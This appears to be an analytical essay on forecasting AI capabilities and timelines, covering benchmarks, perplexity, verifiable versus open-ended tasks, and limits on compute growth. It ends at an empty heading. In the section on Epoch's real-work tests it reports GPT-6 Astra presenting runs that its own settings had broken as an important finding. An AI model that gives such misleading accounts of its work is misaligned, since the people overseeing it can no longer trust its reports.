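Revenue is a useful measure partly because accountants already track it. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold a year as it reached about $10 billion. But revenue also depends on prices, competitors and how quickly customers adopt a product, and this trend cannot last long. Four more years of it would bring revenue to $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy. A forecaster who relies on the trend has to assume that the Automated Coder will arrive before growth slows.

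The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave quite similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be. In their model, each measure only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model then uses the same equations to predict when a company will have that much, so an error in those equations would shift all three dates.

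### Perplexity as a yardstick

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a very different measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. They proposed that AI companies use it to set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit should require adequate safeguards. The idea of using perplexity came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

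The model works through a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If p stands for the probability it gave to the word that actually came, then

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that always gives the actual word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction would give 1.

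Text prediction is an attractive measure for forecasters because nobody has to time people or keep writing harder tasks, and a long passage of fresh text gives a precise figure. Cunningham and colleagues have already used GPT-2's text-prediction performance to measure the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at programming without making it any better at guessing the next word of an article. A company that had reached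 a perplexity limit would therefore have good reason to put its effort into reinforcement learning, and its models could go on improving while their perplexity stayed the same.

Perplexity has the same defect as a basis for predicting when an intelligence explosion will happen. Time horizons began to grow faster when companies turned to reinforcement learning, and a chart of perplexity could easily have failed to show much of that change. There may also be no particular perplexity at which an Automated Coder arrives, because two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in programming ability if one has had more training in programming.

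## Judging whether benchmark gains mean general ability

If reinforcement learning can improve a model's programming without improving its prediction of the next word in an article, progress on one kind of task need not carry over to another. Most of the charts that forecasters extrapolate track performance on programming, mathematics and other tasks that a computer can grade. To predict from these charts when AI will be able to do nearly anything people can do, a forecaster has to infer that rapid gains on the measured tasks reflect rapid gains in general ability.

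Inferring general ability from benchmark gains requires that scores reflect how well AI does outside the test, and that AI improves at untested work about as fast as at the work in the benchmark. Some forecasts depend on this inference more than others. An Automated Coder needs little beyond programming, which the charts cover well. A TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually everything, so any forecast of its date depends almost entirely on the inference. A Superhuman AI Researcher falls in between, and people disagree about where.

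Scores can mislead even within a single task. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the sepsis first.

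### Dreyfus, Moravec and Mitchell

In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, took up a charge that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made half a century earlier. The charge was that researchers would get a program to do something impressive in a small, artificial setting, then treat it as the first step on a continuum leading to human intelligence, so that any later improvement counted as progress towards it. Someone climbing a hill makes measurable progress all the way to the top, but Dreyfus argued that the climber has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on.

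Dreyfus's argument is logically sound, but it doesn't show that any particular line of progress is about to end. It was also stronger in the 1960s, when programmers wrote new rules by hand for each new problem. Today one model can write code, prove theorems and draft reports after much the same kind of training, which gives at least some support to the idea of a continuum. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but anyone who used the argument then to dismiss AI's prospects in mathematics would have been badly wrong by 2026.

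The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that programmers had found it fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and only feels harder to us. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, means that forecasters can't assume AI will master tasks in order of how hard people find them.

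Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, described four such errors in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Dreyfus and Moravec had already described two of them. The third is naming programs and tests after human abilities, which makes a high score on a "reading comprehension" test look like comprehension. The fourth is believing that intelligence is entirely in the brain and doesn't need a body. This last error matters less for an intelligence explosion than for robotics, because AI research happens on computers.

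The warning about names still applies to ARC-AGI-3, a current benchmark that tests AI on unfamiliar games and has "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, in its name. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation behind the test found GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a particularly powerful harness, the set of tools through which a model works. With the standard harness it scored 63 percent, still well ahead of any other public model. Neither score measures general intelligence, and the difference between them comes from the harness.

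These objections are reasons the inference might fail, but they don't help much in predicting where or by how much. The version of the objection that people debate now is more useful because it includes a mechanism.

### Why checkable tasks improve first

Reinforcement learning involves a huge number of attempts, and each one has to be graded. A computer can grade code by running tests, and mathematics by comparing an answer with a known one or checking a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This grading costs very little and is nearly always right. No program can reliably judge a research plan. An expert can give an opinion after a few hours' reading, but experts disagree, and it may take months to find out whether the plan was good. AI companies can therefore give a model far more practice at coding and proving theorems than at planning research.

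Tasks that are easy to check are also easy to turn into benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. An average over such benchmarks over-represents the work at which AI is improving fastest, so anyone who treats it as representative of all work will expect general ability too early. The size of the error depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks.

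AI research includes both checkable and open-ended work. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, have already beaten human experts at training a GPT-2-sized model as efficiently as possible and at using a weak model to train a stronger one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list both results and note that in each case the agents were improving a fixed score. Open-ended research involves choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it and recognising dead ends, which can't be done by improving a fixed score.

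### What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of a checkable field, and AI's progress there has been very fast. Patel recalls that in 2024 models could barely solve any of the problems in a high-school competition. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

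The largest batch came from OpenAI, which released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of the problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42 percent of the problems. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of a typical result very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

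OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result took about eleven attempts and cost $1,100 to $11,000. That success rate is excellent in mathematics, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and researchers can quickly discard the failures. In a field without a good way to check answers, someone might have to read through about 3,600 failures, many of them plausible, to find the 372 useful results.

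Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent, were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim and that a computer may find by searching. In djbinder's list of the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Sceptics have suspected that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples. Given these figures, Patel concedes more than he needs to when he accepts that progress has leaned this way.

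The proofs also carry ideas between distant parts of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer comments on a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found the trick, and two papers that build on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". One of the biggest October results, since overtaken by the November proof, was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. Even there, according to Leech and colleagues, the paper described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proved a new sieve result.

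So AI has combined known ideas with great breadth and persistence, but it is less clear whether it can do more. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Proving a theorem is also far from producing economic value. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. No one had the answers to these problems beforehand. The results therefore show that practice on checkable tasks can produce much more than skill at the practice problems, but they can't show what happens on tasks that are hard to check.

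### Freelance projects and office work

The best evidence of progress on work that is harder to check comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). People judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent, or six projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

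The best score rose more than sixteenfold, even though no program can decide whether a client would accept a piece of design work. That is hard to reconcile with the simple view that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers. If the success rate follows an S-shaped curve like the ones behind METR's horizons and the ECI, another step of the same size along the curve would take the best score to about 95 percent. The other two models are at 21 percent, and repeating their smaller step would take them to 73 percent. This extrapolation is rough, but it would not be surprising if AI could do most of these projects by the end of 2027.

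Like benchmark problems, freelance projects come with a goal already set, since the client has decided what they want, written a brief and supplied the files. Work can be open-ended because the result is hard to grade or because someone still has to work out what to aim for. The Remote Labor Index mainly tests work of the first kind.

Epoch AI's test of its own work contains more of the second. Its staff gave models tasks they do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models in November. None met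 the employee standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

Those two models roughly tied on the ECI, so two models with about the same index score can be 17 points apart on real work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored at least five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the index, about four months of progress at the recent pace, but its average on Epoch's tasks was the same as GPT-6 Astra's in October. Anthropic's new model gained 17 points on Epoch's tasks. If the tasks and grading were similar enough to compare the two rounds, gains on benchmarks carried over to real work at one company and not at the other. A forecaster can't assume that a given gain on the index will always bring the same gain on real work.

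The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. While running a small pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work.

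Still, the finding that "no model passed any task" makes AI look less capable than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, models will keep failing it until no tasks are left. The 65 percent figure also doesn't mean that AI is two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first.

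### Research questions and research judgement

AI research is the open-ended work that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do it, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were still unpublished. They had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

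They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly everything that broke. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own, but the agents gave up their ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

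Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Their reviews were harsh enough that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The more serious limit is that both models are older than the autumn's leading models, and Fable 5.2 might do much better.

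The agents asked AI reviewers for comments on their drafts. One reviewing model, which the researchers had set up, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, companies could use AI verdicts as rewards and train research skill much as they train coding, which could remove the weakness sooner. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

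*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the judgement directly by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which is better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

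Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent nineteen times out of twenty. The best August result was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the difference between it and the November scores may be noise. TASTE does show that several months of rapid progress elsewhere brought no visible improvement here.

A judge that weak would be a poor source of rewards. If its mistakes are random, a judge who is right 60 percent of the time picks the better proposal 20 percentage points more often than the worse one, compared with 100 points for a perfect checker. Detecting a signal one fifth as strong takes about 25 times as many comparisons. At the human rate of 77 percent, it takes three or four times as many. A company might be able to run even 25 times as many, but consistent mistakes would be a worse problem. If the judge consistently favours confident writing over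 sound experiments, for example, more training will only produce more confident writing.

### When only narrow ability accelerates

Cunningham and colleagues modelled a case in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms but stays mediocre at much else. Their model has two kinds of capability, narrow and broad. Better algorithms raise both, but in this version only narrow capability feeds back into AI research.

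The model works with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Let E be the percentage by which the flow of new algorithmic improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency is one percent higher, counting the help from better narrow AI. Then

algorithmic efficiency accelerates if E > 1

broad capability accelerates if E + s > 1

The extra term s describes how the passthrough, the percentage gain in broad capability from a one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency, changes as efficiency improves. If the passthrough stays constant, s is zero and both capabilities accelerate together. If it falls, s is negative.

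Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.2 and s is −0.3. After algorithmic efficiency has doubled ten times, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, so AI research looks like an explosion to the people doing it. But broad capability is growing at half its original speed. An observer who saw only the algorithm charts would wrongly expect a TED-AI very soon.

Cunningham and colleagues think s could be negative if ordinary scaling takes AI past people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data holds it back elsewhere. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They conclude that the passthrough has been roughly constant, but they measure capability with the ECI. Most of its benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so a constant passthrough to the ECI is good evidence about that kind of work but only weak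 evidence about work that is harder to grade.

Gains in narrow skills could spread to other skills in several ways. More efficient training helps with every kind of task, so a company that needs only a third as much compute for its coding model can use the rest for practice at work that is harder to grade. Companies can also use revenue from narrow AI to pay experts to produce data and grade attempts, one of the economic feedback loops that Cunningham and colleagues add in a later version of their model. AI researchers could also develop better judges or training methods that need less grading, and Mowshowitz's expectation of a short gap before a TED-AI depends on something like this succeeding. The rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that at least some of these routes already work, though the TASTE scores suggest that research judgement has not yet benefited.

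### The case for a widening gap and the case from mathematics

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to have founded an organisation whose work will include testing for it. But they object that most evaluations of progress towards that point use tasks with easily verified answers. On their view, research engineering scores should keep rising while agents given a real research question keep producing papers that experts reject, and forecasts based on those scores should keep turning out too early.

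Patel accepts most of the facts behind this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that settles conjectures without suggesting new theories gives them only part of what they value. AI companies want models that are cheaper to train or more capable, and can measure both. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. Trying thousands of ideas to see which ones help would therefore be worth far more in AI research than working through thousands of conjectures is in mathematics.

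Patel's main example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier. Its central mechanism, attention, was already familiar. If an advance that large could be made by combining known ideas, AI systems that excel at combining them might find the next one.

There is some hindsight in this. In 2015 the components of the transformer existed alongside those of many designs that would have failed, and researchers had to guess which were worth the compute. Checking an idea also takes far more resources than it does in mathematics. If AI's ideas for better training succeeded as often as OpenAI's attempts at open problems, a company would run about eleven experiments for each success. It could easily afford that with small experiments, but not with ideas that can only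 be proven in a full-size model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verification takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where it takes many.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because a rejected conference paper shows that an agent can't yet do one kind of research, and an AI company might not need that kind. Kirgis and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising a well-defined score. Patel's argument seems right for the part of AI research that consists of trials that take few resources and have measurable results. The date of a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on the size of the remaining part, which neither side has measured.

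### How a forecaster could tell them apart

Better results in shadow evaluations would be evidence against the widening gap. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with newer models. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the project behind the tests and commits it to stating what each test measures, recording every human intervention, publishing the logs and reporting costs with results. If the original authors begin to accept agents' papers within the next few model releases, the weakness was temporary. Further rejections would not refute Patel, because he thinks AI can transform AI research without that skill.

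The two views differ more sharply about where an AI company's own improvements will come from. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. Breaking that share down by how much each advance cost to check would help even more. If Patel is right, AI should soon devise new architectures and training methods that still work at full scale. If the chasm is real, AI's contributions should stay concentrated in work such as speeding up code, while people still choose which expensive experiments to run.

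Measuring the gap in months is also more useful than measuring it in percentage points. Scores on an old coding test can't rise much above 94 percent, so scores on the Remote Labor Index will get closer to them even if AI is improving faster at coding than at freelance work. To measure the gap in months, a forecaster can record when AI reaches an equivalent level on each kind of task, such as matching a paid professional half the time. If open-ended work always trails by a year, the forecaster can add a year to the date from the benchmark chart. But if AI improves half as fast at open-ended work, two more years of progress on the chart will take four years in that work, and the error from adding only a year will grow with every year of the forecast.

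Until someone has such a series, forecasters who start from benchmarks should give separate dates for narrow and broad milestones and state the lag they assume between them, since giving one date for both assumes no lag.

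## Checking whether computing power can keep growing

Each forecast date comes from a trend that rose while AI companies were using far more compute every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. METR's horizons and the ECI rose over much the same period, so nobody has seen how fast either would rise with a fixed supply of compute. Extending either trend assumes that compute will keep growing at about the old rate, or that something else will compensate for slower growth.

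Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that their total power has grown only about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Training runs grew twice as fast, largely because companies put more of the available chips on a single run and kept them running for longer. Growth from using a larger share of the chips can run out, since no company can use more than all of them.

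Training compute has also become harder to track. The statistics site Our World in Data reports that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations. Grok 4 held the record in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26. The known record less than doubled in those 14 months, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied it by more than six. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 calculations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, though someone replied there that the largest Claude models may have used more.

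Capabilities improved faster than before over the same months. Either the estimates miss the biggest training runs, or companies have found another way to get the same gains as a bigger run. The second explanation seems at least partly right, but the forecast still depends on hardware, because companies find better training methods by running experiments, which also take compute.

### Where a company's compute goes

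Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. R&D compute excludes the compute used to run finished models for customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite this estimate and similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

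This division matters for a forecast of automated research because such research would need compute both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour alone gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both gives ten times the progress. People dispute how far labour can replace experimental compute, but extra compute probably explains some of the recent speedup. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below half after accounting for the company's added R&D compute.

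A company can also hide a compute shortage for a while. Suppose its total R&D compute stops growing when 10 percent goes to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments. The company could still make its final runs 4.5 times larger each year for about 18 months by taking compute from experiments, until none was left for them. A chart of training compute would show no slowdown during that time. Total R&D compute is therefore a better quantity to forecast than the size of the largest training run.

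### Chips and memory

Growth rates for compute differ a lot depending on what Epoch AI measures.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4× | 2023 to 2025 |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3× | since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
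| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |

Quarterly sales are the best guide to the next few years. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 describes the growth of a total built up from past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually fall towards 2.5-fold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) describes the current pace as a decline from 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation of chips. Supply can also rise suddenly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that in a single quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), doubled the computing power it shipped.

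Leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies started with a fifth of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 percent of it within five years. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it in less than three and a half years. Google, Meta and many others want chips too, so the leaders' growth will probably have to slow towards the world's rate well before they reach such shares.

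AI chips also need fast memory beside the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and new memory factories take years to build. A memory shortage limits the number of finished AI chips, however many processors other factories produce. Sales figures for finished chips already reflect this limit, so a forecaster who uses them and also subtracts for memory counts the shortage twice.

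### Electricity, grid connections and local opposition

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity tripled each year, while computing power grew fourfold a year because newer chips do more work per watt. Another five years of tripling would bring OpenAI to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI's plans already include some slowing. It expects a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year if the figure is 12.

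Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. That is a small part of world electricity use, so for now getting power to particular sites is a bigger difficulty than a shortage of energy. A new data centre needs a grid connection or its own generators, and usually permission from a local authority. Utilities may have long queues for connections, and residents may object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills. American utilities and local authorities matter most, because 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These obstacles had not visibly slowed the largest sites by June 2026, when Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre was still doubling every seven months.

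A forecaster has to decide whether such obstacles only make each project take longer or also limit how many can start. Longer projects delay every date by about the same amount, but a limit on new projects also slows growth, which delays later dates more.

### Whether spending can outgrow the economy

In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of world output. The cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 percent a year, and AI chips become roughly 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends multiply the computing power bought each year by about 2.2, not far from the 2.5-fold growth in the sales figures.

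For purchases of computing power to quadruple every year while each dollar buys 30 percent more than the year before, spending would have to roughly triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of world output today. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Anyone who assumes fourfold annual growth in the world's compute up to 2030 has therefore already assumed that speedup, and can't also treat it as a result of the forecast.

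Finance could become a limit sooner than that. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing their spending. Blodget (2026) writes in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave have already borrowed tens of billions of dollars, expecting very fast growth. Interest rates have also risen sharply. Lenders can change their minds within weeks, so finance may well be the limit that takes effect most suddenly.

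Compute would keep growing even if spending on it stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year, and that spending then stays flat while chips keep improving by 30 percent a year. Ignoring worn-out chips, the stock would grow by 87 percent in the first year, 60 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third. Assuming that a funding squeeze would end progress is therefore as large a mistake as ignoring the squeeze.

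### How a slowdown would delay longer time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency improves only through experimental compute, so that extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing. With A for algorithmic efficiency and X for experimental compute, the second assumption is

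yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − b) × X^λ

Here λ describes how much more a company discovers by running more experiments, and b describes how much harder discoveries become as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, proportional to X^λ / A^b. This rate stays constant only when A^b grows as fast as X^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times the growth rate of X.

Now suppose that training compute and experimental compute both grow at a rate g. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/b) × g. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, from which Whitfill and colleagues infer that one percent more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. Therefore

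growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g

Only g can change, so the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute. If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the horizon.

To check part of this, the three authors compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation in horizons within the families, and 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The trend flattened a little at the top, which may mean that returns to compute diminish.

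The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at its 2030 pace. On this path, compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast compares the resulting horizons with a simple extension of the past trend.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50 percent success | 2 years |
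| One-month horizon at 50 percent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80 percent success | 7 years |
| One-week horizon at 50 percent success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones move further because more of the doublings they need come after 2028. This also explains the last row, since diminishing returns raise the compute needed for a one-week horizon.

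The comparison of model families supports the link between training compute and horizons, but it can't show that algorithms improve only through experimental compute, and the size of the delays depends heavily on that assumption. If algorithmic efficiency instead kept rising 3.5-fold a year, the study's own estimate, regardless of compute, the delays would be smaller. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, halving its growth rate would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. Kwa and colleagues also expected a milder effect, because companies short of compute would invest more in algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model and find that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so human labour alone changes the result little.

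AI labour might change a lot, but the model leaves it out. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, and that the model holds only until one begins. Citing the study as evidence against an intelligence explosion would therefore be circular.

Its projected dates have also proved too late. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's two and a quarter hours in August 2025, it would have reached 40 hours in about January 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level in 2026. The delays in the table are probably too long as well, because a faster trend completes more doublings before compute growth slows. Forecasters can still apply the proportional rule to newer figures.

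### Revenue and efficiency as substitutes

A common reply to these limits is that better models bring in revenue, which buys the chips to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model. It has worked well for Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

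The first sign of strain also came that quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue rose to $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. Blodget calculates that revenue grew by 45 percent over the quarter, after 141 percent in the one before, and that it barely rose between July and September. Growth of 45 percent a quarter compounds to more than fourfold a year, enough to match the growth in compute spending, but revenue that stayed flat for several months would not keep up. Anthropic has also made $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

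Revenue also increases one company's computing power more easily than the industry's total. Cunningham and colleagues note that a growing firm can buy more chips as long as it doesn't push up their price much. In 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. A rich company can outbid others for existing chips, but the world's total grows only as fast as people build factories, power stations and data centres. The reply is therefore fairly strong for a leading company over the next two years and much weaker for the 2030s.

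Efficiency gains can replace some hardware. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same chips can therefore run more AI researchers. Reinforcement learning also benefits, since much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks.

However, research may not get the capacity this frees up. Axios points out that usage has grown faster than compute prices have fallen, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Paying customers and experiments then compete for the same chips. Kaplan's figures for Claude show that better algorithms have already reduced the need for giant training runs, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

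### Writing the assumption into a forecast

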